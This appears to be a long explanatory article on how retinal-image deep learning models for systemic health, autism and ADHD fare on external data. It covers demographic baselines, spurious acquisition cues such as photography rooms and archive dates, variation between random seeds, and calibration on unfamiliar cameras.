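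For 37 of the 47 targets, R² was no higher than 0.14 in any external test set. At 0.14, the typical error is only 7% smaller than when guessing the average. This criterion uses only the external results, so it doesn't separate targets that the networks never predicted well from any that they predicted well in the development cohort but not in the external test sets.

Testing many targets on the same photographs helps to explain a failure. In UK Biobank, the R² for creatinine fell almost to zero while height kept about a fifth of its R², so at least part of the loss depended on the target. If a new camera had made the images unreadable to the networks, all 47 predictions would have failed. Chance is a poor explanation for the successes, even with 47 targets. In a test set of 1,000 people, useless predictions typically have a squared correlation with the truth of about 0.001, far below the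 0.26 for creatinine.

A low R² abroad can also exaggerate how much predictive ability a network has lost. Middle-aged Britons are several centimetres taller than middle-aged Koreans, so a network trained in Korea might rank British people correctly by height but predict every height 5 cm too low. If R² is calculated from squared errors, as it usually is, and the standard deviation of height is 9.5 cm, that constant error alone would lower R² by 5²/9.5², or about 0.28. This would reduce the best external result for height to zero, and adding 5 cm to every prediction would restore it. Differences in how laboratories measure creatinine could have a similar effect. The UK Biobank results are therefore good evidence that the networks cannot be used there unchanged, but weaker evidence that British retinas lack the information needed for these predictions.

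### Height by way of sex

On average, men are taller and heavier than women and have more muscle and more creatinine in their blood. A network that estimates sex from the retina could therefore predict all four targets in the table without detecting anything else, so the four successes may reflect only that one ability.

A network could predict height fairly well by inferring only a person's sex. Suppose a population has equal numbers of men and women, men average 13 cm taller, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 cm. Each sex's average is then 6.5 cm from the overall average, so the difference between the sexes contributes 6.5² = 42 to the variance, and the spread within each sex contributes 7² = 49. Predicting height from sex alone would give an R² of 42/91, or 0.46. Rim and colleagues' network reached 0.42 for height in its internal test.

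A network does not predict sex perfectly. If it is right 90% of the time, the people it classes as men are on average only 10.4 cm taller than those it classes as women, and R² falls to 5.2²/91, or 0.30. If it is right 79% of the time, about the accuracy Korot and colleagues found at Moorfields, R² is at most about 0.15. A network that predicts sex and assigns the average height for that sex could achieve any of the external results for height, which range from 0.08 to 0.28.

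This calculation does not prove that the height network works this way. Calculating R² separately for men and women would help test it. R² would be about zero in both groups if the network uses only sex, and higher if it also detects something else related to height.

Similarly, a network can use age to predict many blood values. Kidney function declines with age, and doctors usually report it as an estimated filtration rate, which a formula derives from creatinine, age and sex. The current American formula multiplies the result by 0.9938 for every year of age, so the estimates for two people of the same sex with identical creatinine differ by 17% if they are 30 years apart. A network that can tell their ages from retinal images can predict this difference even if the images contain no information about their kidneys.

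Age and sex, unlike a camera's tint, are truly related to muscle and kidney function. But a clinic already knows them, so a network that only infers them from the image gives the doctor no new information. An external test will not reveal this problem, because older people have weaker kidneys and men have more creatinine almost everywhere. External tests also miss other cues shared by the training and test data, such as those in COVID-19 chest X-rays.

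A network that predicts blood tests or body measurements by estimating age can do so abroad only if it still estimates age well there, and the evidence on that is mixed. Age is among the easiest traits to predict from a retinal photograph. *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images* (2026) reports an R² of 0.78 and a mean error of 2.99 years on UK Biobank photographs not used in training, and describes the method as generalising to the Rotterdam Study in the Netherlands. A Japanese model that combines photographs with a measure of blood sugar performed less consistently. HealthDay's *AI model of retinal age can predict clinical aging* (2026) gives its mean error as 2.78 years internally, 3.39 years in an external cohort of 135 eyes, and 8.63 years in another cohort of 4,992 eyes.

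An error of 8.63 years is very large. If a cohort's ages are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 years, predicting the average age for everyone would give a mean absolute error of about 8 years. The model could still have ranked people by age if most of its error was a constant offset, but without adjustment its predictions would provide little information about age, or anything that depends on age, in that cohort.

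Haemoglobin, the oxygen-carrying protein in red blood cells, raises the same question because adult men have more of it than adult women. *Application of Deep Learning to Retinal-Image-Based Oculomics for Evaluation of Systemic Health* (2022), a review, describes a model by Mitani and colleagues that detected anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, with an AUROC of 0.74 from the retinal photograph alone. Adding age, sex, ethnicity and blood pressure raised the AUROC to 0.88. To know how much the photograph contributed to the 0.88, one also needs the AUROC from those four variables without the photograph.

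### A baseline that travels with the model

That third figure is a demographic baseline, a simple model that predicts the same target from age, sex and similar facts, without an image. Babenko, Traynis and colleagues (2023) built one for each external test in *A deep learning model for novel systemic biomarkers in photographs*. Their photographs show the front of the eye, including the lids, white, iris and pupil, so their results are not direct evidence about the retina. The same comparison works equally well for fundus photographs.

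Babenko and colleagues trained a network on 123,130 photographs of 38,398 people with diabetes at 11 screening sites in Los Angeles County to predict whether blood and urine measurements lay beyond chosen limits. They selected the nine most promising targets on a separate tuning set and fixed this list before running the network on any validation data. They also required stronger evidence for each target than usual (p below 0.0056 instead of 0.05), because testing nine targets increases the probability of at least one false positive.

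The three validation sets differed increasingly from the training data. Set A came from three other Los Angeles sites with similar patients, about 80% of them Hispanic. Sets B and C came from veterans' clinics around Atlanta, where 95% and 85% of the patients were men and nearly all of those with a recorded ethnicity were Black or white. Set B also included people without diabetes. The sites used Topcon fundus cameras, and those in Atlanta also used Zeiss ones. Patients sat slightly further back than usual. Babenko and colleagues excluded no photograph for poor quality, so their results are not affected by the kind of selection that removed a third of the Moorfields photographs.

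The baselines were logistic regressions, which add up a weighted score for each fact about a patient and convert the total into a probability. Babenko and colleagues fitted them to the same Los Angeles patients as the network, then tested both at the new sites. A baseline fitted to Atlanta patients would have had an advantage over the network when tested there.

On set A, the network beat the baseline on most targets. For sets B and C, the published abstract lists gains of 7.3 to 13.2 percentage points of AUROC for only two targets, urine albumin and haemoglobin. Albumin is a protein that leaks into urine when the kidneys' filters are damaged. The tables in the preprint, *Discovering novel systemic biomarkers in photos of the external eye* (2022), give the scores for the five targets that could be tested outside Los Angeles.

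| Target | Set A: baseline / network | Set B: baseline / network | Set C: baseline / network |
|---|---|---|---|
| High urine albumin | 0.668 / 0.750 | 0.532 / 0.664 | 0.544 / 0.661 |
| Low haemoglobin | 0.628 / 0.822 | 0.665 / 0.738 | no data |
| Reduced kidney filtration | 0.720 / 0.805 | 0.740 / 0.737 | 0.705 / 0.716 |
| Low white cell count | 0.600 / 0.726 | 0.682 / 0.645 | no data |
| Low platelet count | 0.638 / 0.711 | 0.662 / 0.589 | no data |

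On set B, the network scored 0.738 for low haemoglobin and 0.737 for reduced kidney filtration. It beat the baseline, a regression that used no retinal images, by 7 points for haemoglobin but only matched it for kidney filtration. Without the baselines, the two external validations would look equally successful. Urine albumin had a lower score than either but the largest gain over its baseline.

For platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, the network scored 7.3 points higher than the baseline in Los Angeles but 7.3 points lower on set B. It also scored lower than the baseline there for white cells. The baseline for set B included ethnicity, and people of African ancestry have lower white cell counts on average, which probably helps explain why the baseline improved on that set.

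### What beating a baseline establishes

Two models can reach the same AUROC using different information, so a tie with the baseline does not show that the network had detected only age, sex and ethnicity. When Babenko and colleagues adjusted for the baseline variables, the network's score still predicted kidney filtration with p below 0.0001 in all three sets, so it contained additional information. With thousands of patients, however, even a tiny contribution could be statistically significant. It is more useful to measure how much the baseline improves when the image is added.

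They built such a combined model and tried it on set A, where it did no better than the network alone. The photograph evidently already supplied whatever the demographic facts could add. This is less surprising because, to improve the network's performance, they had also trained it to predict the baseline variables (age, sex, ethnicity and years with diabetes) alongside the laboratory values.

Disease severity also matters. The network beat the baseline in every set, by 11 to 17 points, at detecting severely reduced filtration, defined as below half the limit used in the table. Babenko and colleagues suggest that a moderate reduction stands out less in older patients because filtration declines naturally with age. The results on set A fit this explanation. At the table's limit, the gain was 14 points in patients aged up to 50 and 3 points in those over 70, although the older group had only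 69 positive cases.

A network's gain over a baseline depends on what the baseline includes. On set A, the baseline included how many years each patient had lived with diabetes, an important predictor that the Atlanta data lacked. For urine albumin, the baseline's score fell from 0.668 on set A to 0.532 on set B, while the network's fell from 0.750 to 0.664. The gain therefore grew from 8 to 13 points even though the network's own score fell. Some of that gain may come from detecting how long a patient has had diabetes or, on set B, whether the patient has it at all.

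Duration of diabetes is unlikely to explain all of the network's advantage over the baseline. When Babenko and colleagues divided the set A patients by years with diabetes, the network still beat the baseline for urine albumin by 20 points among those with 5 to 10 years of diabetes and by 14 points among those with more than 10. The gain was 5 points among those with up to 5 years, which could be due to chance. Adding blood pressure and body mass index to the baseline also did not eliminate the network's advantage on set A.

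The problem with haemoglobin is different. Anaemia makes people pale, and on set A a network trained on photographs reduced to 5 by 5 pixels still beat the baseline. Images that coarse cannot show a blood vessel or the texture of the iris, so much of the information must lie in broad colour. On set B, performance worsened faster as the resolution fell, and Babenko and colleagues noticed that whole images tended to look yellowish. The fall in the gain from 19 points to 7 may therefore be partly due to acquisition shift affecting colour, which is a real sign of disease.

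Seven points can still matter in practice. Among the 5% of set B patients with the highest network scores, 12.2% had low haemoglobin, compared with 3.5% of those the baseline ranked highest. The rate across the whole set was 3.9%, so selecting patients by the baseline was no better than selecting them at random.

### How often researchers make both comparisons

External validation remains uncommon in this field. *Use of artificial intelligence with retinal imaging in screening for diabetes-associated complications* (Yang, Bee and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 38 studies that used retinal images to predict diabetes, its risk factors or its complications elsewhere in the body. Twelve of them (32%) included external validation. *Artificial intelligence in fundus photography for type 2 diabetes* (Huang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found validation on geographically independent cohorts in only a minority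 of 58 studies. Studies rarely examined the effect of changing the device. For AI in eye disease generally, *Artificial Intelligence in Eye Disease* (Alharbi, Alharbi and colleagues, 2026) confirmed external validation in 130 of 270 studies (48%).

*Detection and Risk Prediction of Diabetes Related Kidney Disease Using Retinal Images* (Otabir, Tegegne and colleagues, 2026) found only six eligible studies. Four included external tests, and four compared a photograph-based model with one that used only clinical data, but just two reported that comparison on external data. The clinical models in those two studies were harder to beat than one that used only demographics, because they also used measurements such as blood sugar, blood pressure or urine dipstick results.

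| External cohort | Photograph only | Clinical data only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore, eye disease study | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Singapore, people with type 2 diabetes | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Australia, high-risk heart patients | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Northern Ireland, older adults | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| South Korea, health screening | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The first four rows (all AUROCs) come from one model, which Betzler's group trained in Singapore in 2023, separately from its work on predicting sex. Adding the photograph to the clinical data raised the AUROC by 3 and 6 points in the two Singapore cohorts and made almost no difference in Australia and Northern Ireland. The latter two cohorts had only 460 and 265 participants, so the study could have missed a small benefit. The last row is from a Korean model by Bhak and colleagues. Its photograph-only version scored 0.90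 in internal testing, but at the new site the urine test did better without the photograph than with it.

Otabir and colleagues emphasise that the combined models consistently beat those using the photograph alone, a comparison that measures the value of the clinical data. They acknowledge that the advantage from adding the photograph, which is the difference between the last two columns, was inconsistent.

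An external score for a combined model can be misleading when nobody reports separate scores for its parts. Cho's group used retinal photographs and clinical data to predict who would develop kidney disease within five years. The combined model had an AUROC of 0.81 in South Korea and 0.72 in UK Biobank. In South Korea, the photographs alone had scored 0.61 and the clinical data alone 0.79. Otabir and colleagues list no separate scores for UK Biobank, so most or all of the model's performance there could have come from the clinical data.

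The best evidence for the retina comes from Meng's group, which used data from 121,578 people in Shanghai. Its photograph-only model scored 0.84 internally, against 0.68 for clinical data, and between 0.79 and 0.83 in ten external cohorts from five countries. The review gives no external scores for the clinical model, so the size of the photographs' advantage in those cohorts is uncertain, though it would have had to shrink a great deal to disappear. Where the data allowed, Meng's group also counted albumin in the urine as a sign of kidney disease, whereas Betzler's and Bhak's groups relied on estimated filtration rate, which is calculated partly from age. This may explain some of the difference in their results, since urine albumin was also the target for which photographs added most in Babenko and colleagues' tests outside Los Angeles.

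## A perfect autism score from one hospital

In *Development of Deep Ensembles to Screen for Autism and Symptom Severity*, Kim, Hong and colleagues (2023) reported an AUROC, sensitivity and specificity of 1.00 for autism. None of the models described so far reached that AUROC. (This group works at Severance Hospital in Seoul and is not the Kim, Noh group that predicted sex at Bundang.) Their networks sorted photographs of children and adolescents into autism and "typical development", which here means no psychiatric diagnosis. The study used 1,890 photographs of 958 participants, half of them autistic. All the photographs came from Severance, and there was no external test.

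A perfect score is surprising because doctors diagnose autism from behaviour and cannot recognise it by looking at a retina. The small amount of data makes it more surprising. Kim and colleagues trained on about 1,600 photographs, 85% of the total. When Berk's group trained networks to predict sex from a similar number of Vancouver photographs, none scored higher than 0.69. Autism might conceivably leave a much clearer mark on the retina than sex does, but a difference in how the hospital photographed the two groups would be a simpler explanation.

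The paper's 95% confidence interval, 1.00 to 1.00, understates the uncertainty in the score. Kim and colleagues calculated it by bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws the test results at random and recalculates the score. If the original results contain no errors, every redraw gives a perfect score. A 15% test set holds about 144 children, and finding no errors among them is still compatible with a true error rate of about 2%.

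### One department's patients, another department's archive

Kim and colleagues recruited the autistic children through the hospital's department of child and adolescent psychiatry between April and October 2022. They took the control photographs from the ophthalmology department's records, which dated from December 2007 to February 2023. The autism photographs therefore span 7 months, compared with 183 for the controls. If the controls were spread evenly over that period, only about 18 of the 479 were photographed in the same seven months as the autistic children. A network that could tell only whether a photograph was taken in those seven months would then have a sensitivity of 1.00, a specificity of 0.96 and an AUROC of 0.98.

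Staff also photographed the two groups in different rooms, according to the study's supplement, as quoted in *About Those “AI Can Diagnose Autism!” Claims* (2024), a critique on the website Thinking Person's Guide to Autism. The autistic children were photographed in a dedicated space "designed to be warm and welcoming", with their caregivers present, and the controls in a general ophthalmology examination room. The room therefore differed with diagnosis, and the lighting, operator and camera may have too. The study's methods section does not name a camera, and an eye department is likely to replace or readjust its camera at least once in fifteen years.

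Most of the control photographs also had text panels showing the child's age, sex and examination date. A network could have scored perfectly just by detecting the panels, so Kim and colleagues cropped the top and bottom 10% of the images for the models that separated autism from typical development. They did not crop the images for the models that predicted severity within the autism group, presumably because the autistic children's photographs had no panels.

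Text panels like these usually come from the software that exports a photograph from the camera's database. That software may also resize the image, compress it or adjust its colours, and cropping out the text does not undo those changes. The panels therefore suggest that the two sets of photographs reached the researchers by different routes. Public collections of chest X-rays for COVID-19 have a similar flaw.

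The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to equipment. Children whose photographs are in an eye department's archive usually went there for a reason. Kim and colleagues excluded eye diseases that can affect the fundus, such as glaucoma, but they do not list short sight, which can alter the shape of the optic disc and the tissue around it. If short sight was more common among the controls, a network could have separated the groups by a real feature of the eye that was unrelated to autism.

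### Why the internal checks could not find the problem

The two groups had the same mean age (7.8 years) and the same proportion of boys (81.8%). This matching is a strength because it rules out the age cue that Sharma found in PAPILA. But it equalises only age and sex, so the two groups' photographs could still have been taken on different dates or in different rooms.

Kim and colleagues also split the data by patient, but all 479 autistic children were photographed in the same room, so a network could still recognise the room.

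The study also used ten-fold cross-validation, which divides the data in ten different ways and trains a model on each division. Averaging the results protects against a lucky split, but every division had the same defect because the autism photographs always came from psychiatry in 2022 and the controls from the ophthalmology archive. For the same reason, changing the share of test data to 10% or 20% did not change the score.

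In a deep ensemble, researchers train several networks separately on the same task, five in this case, and average their outputs. Averaging cancels mistakes that differ between networks, but it does not remove the effect of a false cue that all five have learned. Thinking Person's Guide to Autism suggests that the ensemble allowed the model to pick up such a subtle difference between rooms. That is probably wrong, because single networks in the study also scored 1.00.

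Kim and colleagues also measured the ensemble's uncertainty by its entropy, which is 0 when the model gives one answer a probability of 100% and 1 when it divides the probability equally. The mean entropy was 0.01 on the test photographs, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.9%, and 0.8 on 962 photographs of diseased eyes from a public collection. Kim and colleagues conclude that the models could robustly quantify their uncertainty. However, the public photographs differed in origin as well as in disease, so the result would look the same if the networks depended on how Severance makes its images.

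The public collection also contained 38 photographs of healthy eyes, which Kim and colleagues left out because their own data already included children without eye disease. These photographs could have served as a rough external test of specificity. Few of the people photographed are likely to be autistic, so a model that detects autism should have classified nearly all of them as typical. Some may have been adults, which would have limited the test, but it would have required no new data.

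### A heat map centred on the optic disc

Kim and colleagues' heat maps highlighted the area of the optic disc. To check the maps, they blacked out each photograph 5% at a time, starting with the areas that scored lowest for importance, and measured the AUROC at each step. It barely changed even when 95% of the image was blacked out. They conclude that the disc is crucial for telling autism from typical development, noting that the AUROC was still 1.00 with only the 10% of the image that contained it.

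The experiment shows that this small patch was enough for the classification, but not what the network detected there. The networks worked on images of 224 by 224 pixels, so 10% is about 5,000 pixels, or a square of roughly 71 by 71. That is plenty for measuring tint, brightness or sharpness, which the camera and its software affect across the whole photograph. Compression can also leave traces throughout an image, although shrinking the photographs to this size would have removed the finest ones.

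A false cue of this kind could even produce a heat map centred on the disc. The disc is usually the brightest part of a fundus photograph and has some of its sharpest edges, so differences in exposure or focus may be easiest to detect there. Kim and colleagues used a heat map computed from the whole image to choose which region of each photograph to keep. If the maps differed slightly in shape between the two groups, the outline of the remaining patch would give the model another cue to the diagnosis.

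Erasing the disc and keeping everything else would have been more informative. If the AUROC stayed near 1.00, that would mean the disc was not crucial and the information was spread across the photograph, as a camera's tint would be. Using only an equally small patch of plain retina, far from the disc and the large vessels, would be a similar test. A fall to 0.5 in both tests would support a cue located at the disc, though that cue could still come from the exposure.

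### Severity scores within the autism group

In the same study, Kim and colleagues also trained models to separate severe from milder autism. They used only photographs from the autism group, so the room and the dates can have had little effect on this comparison. They measured severity with the ADOS-2, a structured observation by a trained professional, and with the SRS-2, a questionnaire that a caregiver usually fills in.

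| Task | Photographs | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Autism or typical development | 1,890 | 1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) |
| Severe or milder autism, ADOS-2 | 305 | 0.74 (0.67 to 0.80) |
| Severe or milder autism, SRS-2 | 556 | 0.44 (0.38 to 0.50) |

For the SRS-2, the models did no better than guessing. Even the 0.74 for the ADOS-2 is uncertain. When Kim and colleagues used 20% of the children for testing, the AUROC was 0.71, with an interval from 0.52 to 0.90. These results are lower than the perfect score, as one would expect if the networks had relied on the difference between the two collections, because that difference disappears when every photograph comes from the same collection.

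The severity results may also have innocent explanations. The severity models had far fewer photographs to learn from. The ADOS-2 scores had a standard deviation of only 1.3 points, so the cut-off at 8 must have separated many children who were a point or two apart. Kim and colleagues suggest that the SRS-2 result was worse because caregivers complete the form in a few dozen minutes and measure severity less accurately than professionals do. Autism may change the retina early in development by an amount unrelated to later symptoms.

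That last possibility conflicts with Kim and colleagues' view that the retina changes in proportion to severity. If they are right, mildly affected children should be harder to tell from controls than severely affected ones, and the networks should have misclassified at least a few of them, but they misclassified none. The score also stayed at 1.00 when Kim and colleagues trained and tested the networks only on four-year-olds, the youngest children in the study. A biological signal would probably weaken somewhere across such different conditions, unlike a cue from how the photographs were collected.

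### The evidence for a real retinal difference

It is plausible that autism might be visible in the retina. The retina develops from the same embryonic tissue as the brain, and mice with mutations in autism-related genes have abnormal retinas. An earlier Hong Kong study, *A machine learning approach for retinal images analysis* (Lai, Lee and colleagues, 2020), reported a sensitivity of 0.96 and a specificity of 0.91 for autism. Its sample was small, and the lower bounds of the confidence intervals were 0.76 and 0.71.

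Kim and colleagues also cite three studies that found a thinner retinal nerve fibre layer in autistic people. The fibres in this layer run across the retina and leave the eye through the optic disc. The researchers argue that it makes sense that the disc was important to the networks, since a thinner layer tends to go with a smaller disc.

Other studies have found thinner retinal layers in autistic people, thicker layers or no overall difference, as reviewed in *Retinal Structures in Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Montazeri, Liu and Emami-Naeini, 2025). The paper also compares UK Biobank OCT scans of 49 autistic adults and 86 matched controls. The nerve fibre layer was 2.5 micrometres thicker in the autistic group (95% interval 1.0 to 4.1).

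Their study is useful here because UK Biobank scanned everyone with the same protocol, whether or not they were autistic. The difference in thickness it found is about half a standard deviation. If thickness follows a bell curve in each group, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, whereas an AUROC that rounds to 1.00 would require a difference of more than 3.6 standard deviations. A network can combine many features, and middle-aged volunteers who mostly need little support may differ less from controls than children in a psychiatry department do, but the gap is still very wide. Unlike an OCT scan, an ordinary fundus photograph also does not measure thickness directly.

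Kim and colleagues acknowledge that using a single hospital may limit how well their findings generalise, but they defend the choice as a way to control variation from different photography settings. Variation that is the same in both groups mostly adds noise and does little harm to a comparison. Even a small difference in settings can ruin the comparison, however, if it separates the patients from the controls. Working in one hospital reduced the general variation but left the difference between the groups in place. The paper lists five limitations and does not include that difference.

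### Criticism and later models

Thinking Person's Guide to Autism argues that the separate rooms make the study useless and that the model "obviously" recognised them. The first claim is fair if it is limited to the perfect score, but the second is an inference. The critique also says that a network that had truly learned to detect autism would have found at least one undiagnosed child among the 479 controls. But at the American rate of 1 in 36 that Kim and colleagues quote, a test set with 72 controls would include about two autistic children, and the study had excluded anyone with a diagnosis. It would not be surprising to find no undiagnosed child in a group that size.

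Much of the same team later studied ADHD (attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder) with a similar collection. For *Retinal fundus imaging as biomarker for ADHD using machine learning for screening*, Choi, Hong and colleagues recruited 323 children with ADHD, again between April and October 2022, and again took the controls from older records. Their models had AUROCs of 0.955 to 0.969. The ADHD Evidence Project (2026) thinks these results are more likely to come from a flawed method than from biology, and suspects technical quirks in the dataset. It asks for identical cameras, controls from the general community and tests at outside hospitals.

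The ADHD models worked from measurements of the vessels and disc in each photograph, made by a program called AutoMorph, rather than from raw pixels. These measurements still depend on the camera. Such a program misses faint vessels in a blurred photograph and so measures a lower vessel density, and a disc that is 340 pixels tall in one camera's images may be 300 pixels tall in another's.

Other work now builds on the 2023 result. *RetinaMind* (Kang, 2026), a poster that won a high school student second place in a national American science competition, cites both Korean studies and describes a model that is 89% accurate at diagnosing autism and ADHD. The poster includes heat maps as support but reports no external test. In Smithsonian magazine's *This High Schooler Developed an A.I. Tool to Diagnose Autism and ADHD*, Kang says that telling autistic from neurotypical people is "not very difficult",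 since earlier studies came close to 100%, and that telling the disorders apart is much harder.

That pattern would arise if researchers had photographed both groups of patients differently from the controls, or if autism and ADHD had similar effects on the retina. Paul Lipkin, a paediatrician interviewed by Smithsonian magazine, cautions that any retinal differences may not be specific to either condition.

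None of this later work tests the 2023 networks on another hospital's photographs. It is strongly suspected that Kim and colleagues' model relies on a false cue, but nobody has proved it.

### Photographing both groups in the same way

Severance could test the suspicion cheaply by photographing a few new children from each group in both rooms, using each room's usual equipment and software. This would separate the effect of the diagnosis from that of the room, similar to how Zhang and colleagues reversed the link between their artificial marker and the severity of retinopathy.

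| New photograph | Answer if the network detects autism | Answer if it detects the room |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic child, dedicated room | Autism | Autism |
| Autistic child, general room | Autism | Typical |
| Typical child, dedicated room | Typical | Autism |
| Typical child, general room | Typical | Typical |

The original study had only the first and last of these combinations, where both explanations predict the same answer. Testing the other two would require very few children. With 20 autistic and 20 typical children photographed in the same room, a network that could not detect autism would usually have an AUROC between about 0.32 and 0.68, far below 1.00.

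This would not show whether the model works elsewhere, or whether it had relied on the age of the archive photographs instead of the room. To find out, a second hospital would have to photograph new cases and controls on the same machine during the same weeks, in mixed order, and export the images with the same software. The operator should not know which children are autistic. The controls should come from schools or the wider community, because children from an eye clinic might differ in short sight or other eye problems. The researchers would then run the unchanged 2023 networks on these images.

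If the AUROC came out near 0.5, the perfect score would have depended almost entirely on peculiarities of the original collection, unless a real signal was lost with the new camera. Training a new network on the second hospital's images would help distinguish these explanations. If that network also failed after training on a reasonable number of photographs, there would be little reason to think that an ordinary fundus photograph contains much information about autism.

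A high AUROC would rule out the rooms, the dates and the export software as explanations, but some other cues would remain. Montazeri and colleagues point out that autistic people may have difficulty keeping their gaze steady during imaging. Their photographs could be blurrier, or have the optic disc further from its usual position, at any hospital and with any camera. Medication could be another shared cue, since Kim and colleagues did not fully control for the drugs the autistic children were taking. To rule out unsteady gaze as the explanation, the researchers would have to compare photographs of equal sharpness and similar framing, and preferably include children who find it hard to sit still for reasons other than autism.

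## Identically trained diabetic retinopathy models on an unseen camera

To check the 2023 autism result, a second hospital would need the study's original networks. New networks trained on the same photographs with the same program would probably score just as well at Severance but might score differently elsewhere, because training involves chance. The program usually starts some weights at random values and shuffles the photographs. A number called the random seed fixes these choices, so changing only the seed produces a network with different weights.

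D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) made underspecification a prominent concern in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on an internal test. They compare it to a system with more unknowns than equations. For example, x + y = 10 has infinitely many solutions, and nothing in the equation favours one of them.

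### Two networks with the same internal score

Suppose a network measures the lesions in a photograph by their edges (a) and by their colour (b), and the two measurements agree on every camera in the training data. The network multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results, and converts the total t into a probability of disease, 1/(1 + e^−t). If weights that add up to 2 fit the data best, then 1.8 for edges and 0.2 for colour fit as well as 0.2 for edges and 1.8 for colour. With either pair of weights, an eye with a = b = 1 gets a total of 2, or a probability of 88%.

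A new camera with duller colours lowers b by 1 in every photograph. No internal test could have distinguished the two networks, but for the same eye, the one that relies on edges now gives a total of 1.8, or 86%, and the one that relies on colour gives 0.2, or 55%.

The same thing can happen with a false cue. If b were the tint of one clinic's camera, and it predicted the diagnosis as well as the lesions did, some training runs might produce networks that relied on the tint while others produced networks that ignored it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from structural failure, where a network cannot get the best internal score without the false cue. Their example is surgeons' ink beside moles, which can reflect medical knowledge that is not visible in the picture. Every well-trained network should then use the ink and fail in much the same way without it. If only some well-trained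 networks fail at a new site, they did not need the cue to get the best internal score.

Later work adds evidence that seeds change what a network learns. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that two models can use different evidence to reach the same answer on a case. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (2026) compared which chest X-ray images different networks represent as most similar. When two networks trained on labelled images differed only in seed or size, they agreed on few of these matches.

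### Ten models and a fifth camera

D'Amour and colleagues took a network already trained to classify everyday photographs and fine-tuned it (trained it further) to detect diabetic retinopathy, using fundus photographs from EyePACS and eye hospitals in India. They did this ten times, changing only the random starting values. The training photographs came from four types of camera, and the team kept photographs from a fifth type for testing.

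The ten models' AUROCs varied more on the 287 photographs from the fifth camera than on the 3,712 in the standard test set, and more than on most of the four familiar cameras taken separately. The published chart shows each model's deviation from the average on a relative scale, so readers cannot tell from it how many points of AUROC separated the best model from the worst.

Random error alone would be about 3.6 times as large with 287 photographs as with 3,712. D'Amour and colleagues therefore compared the two standard deviations with a z-test, which divides their difference by its standard error. They estimated the standard errors with the jackknife, which recalculates a result many times, leaving out part of the data each time. They found z = 2.47 (one-sided p = 0.007) and concluded that sample size does not easily explain the difference.

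That p-value probably overstates the evidence. Even ten equally good models will get different scores on a small test set, so noise makes the measured spread between models larger on average as well as less certain. A standard error accounts only for the uncertainty, and D'Amour and colleagues describe no correction for the upward bias. If the jackknife left out one photograph at a time, a rough calculation suggests that ten equally good models with independent errors would produce a z of about 2 in this comparison, not far below the observed 2.47.

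In an experiment with everyday photographs, they trained 50 copies of a standard network, ResNet-50, and tested them on a large image collection and on heavily pixelated versions of the same images. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.001 on the originals and 0.024 on the pixelated versions. The collection is large enough that sample size cannot explain this difference, and a copy's accuracy on the originals poorly predicted its accuracy on the pixelated versions. The evidence that identically trained models vary more on unfamiliar kinds of images is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much they vary on the fifth retinal camera.

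### When a score of 80% means something else

AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. But a patient with an 80% risk would appear to have a 40% risk, and a clinic that refers everyone above 50% would not refer that patient.

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the photographs it scores near 0.8 show the disease. A calibration curve plots the share of photographs that show the disease in each group of similar predicted probabilities. For a perfectly calibrated model, the curve is a diagonal line.

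D'Amour and colleagues plotted these curves for two of their ten models. The curves nearly coincided on each of cameras 1 to 4 but differed markedly on camera 5. Training penalises wrong probabilities, which pushes every network towards the same curve on the cameras in the training data, but not on an unfamiliar camera. In the earlier example with edges and colour, the duller camera lowered every total by the same amount, so both networks would keep their AUROC while their probabilities diverged.

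These curves are also uncertain. The published pair may be an extreme one among the 45 possible pairs of the ten models. If the 287 photographs were split into ten equal groups of about 29, an observed frequency near 50% would have a standard error of 9 percentage points. But both models scored the same photographs, so an unusual sample would affect both curves and is less likely to explain a large gap between them.

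The expected calibration error, a common summary of calibration, is the average gap between predicted probability and actual accuracy. Sourav and colleagues compared two ways of combining their networks' outputs: an equal vote, and a weighted mix that gives more weight to a network specialising in the optic disc. They tested both on two public collections unused in training. The weighted mix had a larger error than the equal vote on RFMiD (0.083 against 0.046) but a smaller one on JSIEC (0.051 against 0.072). Good calibration at one new site is therefore weak evidence of good calibration at another.

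Developers can use calibration methods to adjust a model's probabilities after training, but results on familiar data do not reliably predict which method will work on external data. For most of the retinopathy models in *MVC-Bench* (2026), how the methods ranked on familiar data had little or no positive relationship with how they ranked on external data.

Averaging several networks is more promising. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks, including grading retinopathy on photographs from different equipment and places. Averaging three models generally improved calibration on the shifted data. D'Amour and colleagues caution that averaging is not guaranteed to help, because some of the models may do badly in the new setting, and a carefully chosen single model could do better.

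### Newer measurements of variation between runs

The 2020 experiment used one network design and one unfamiliar camera. Rahman, Ahmed and Ahmed (2026), in *Cross-Dataset Generalization of Glaucoma Detection CNNs*, trained five designs on each of three public glaucoma collections, with three random seeds per combination. They tested each of the 45 networks on held-out images from its own training collection and on all images from the other two. The mean AUROC was 0.913 on the held-out images and 0.702 on the other collections. The table gives the standard deviation between seeds.

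| Network design | AUROC, own collection | AUROC, other collections | Specificity, own collection | Specificity, other collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 0.009 | 0.019 | 0.040 | 0.076 |
| DenseNet121 | 0.009 | 0.034 | 0.026 | 0.036 |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.024 | 0.018 | 0.057 | 0.104 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 0.015 | 0.002 | 0.057 | 0.170 |
| InceptionV3 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.011 | 0.119 |

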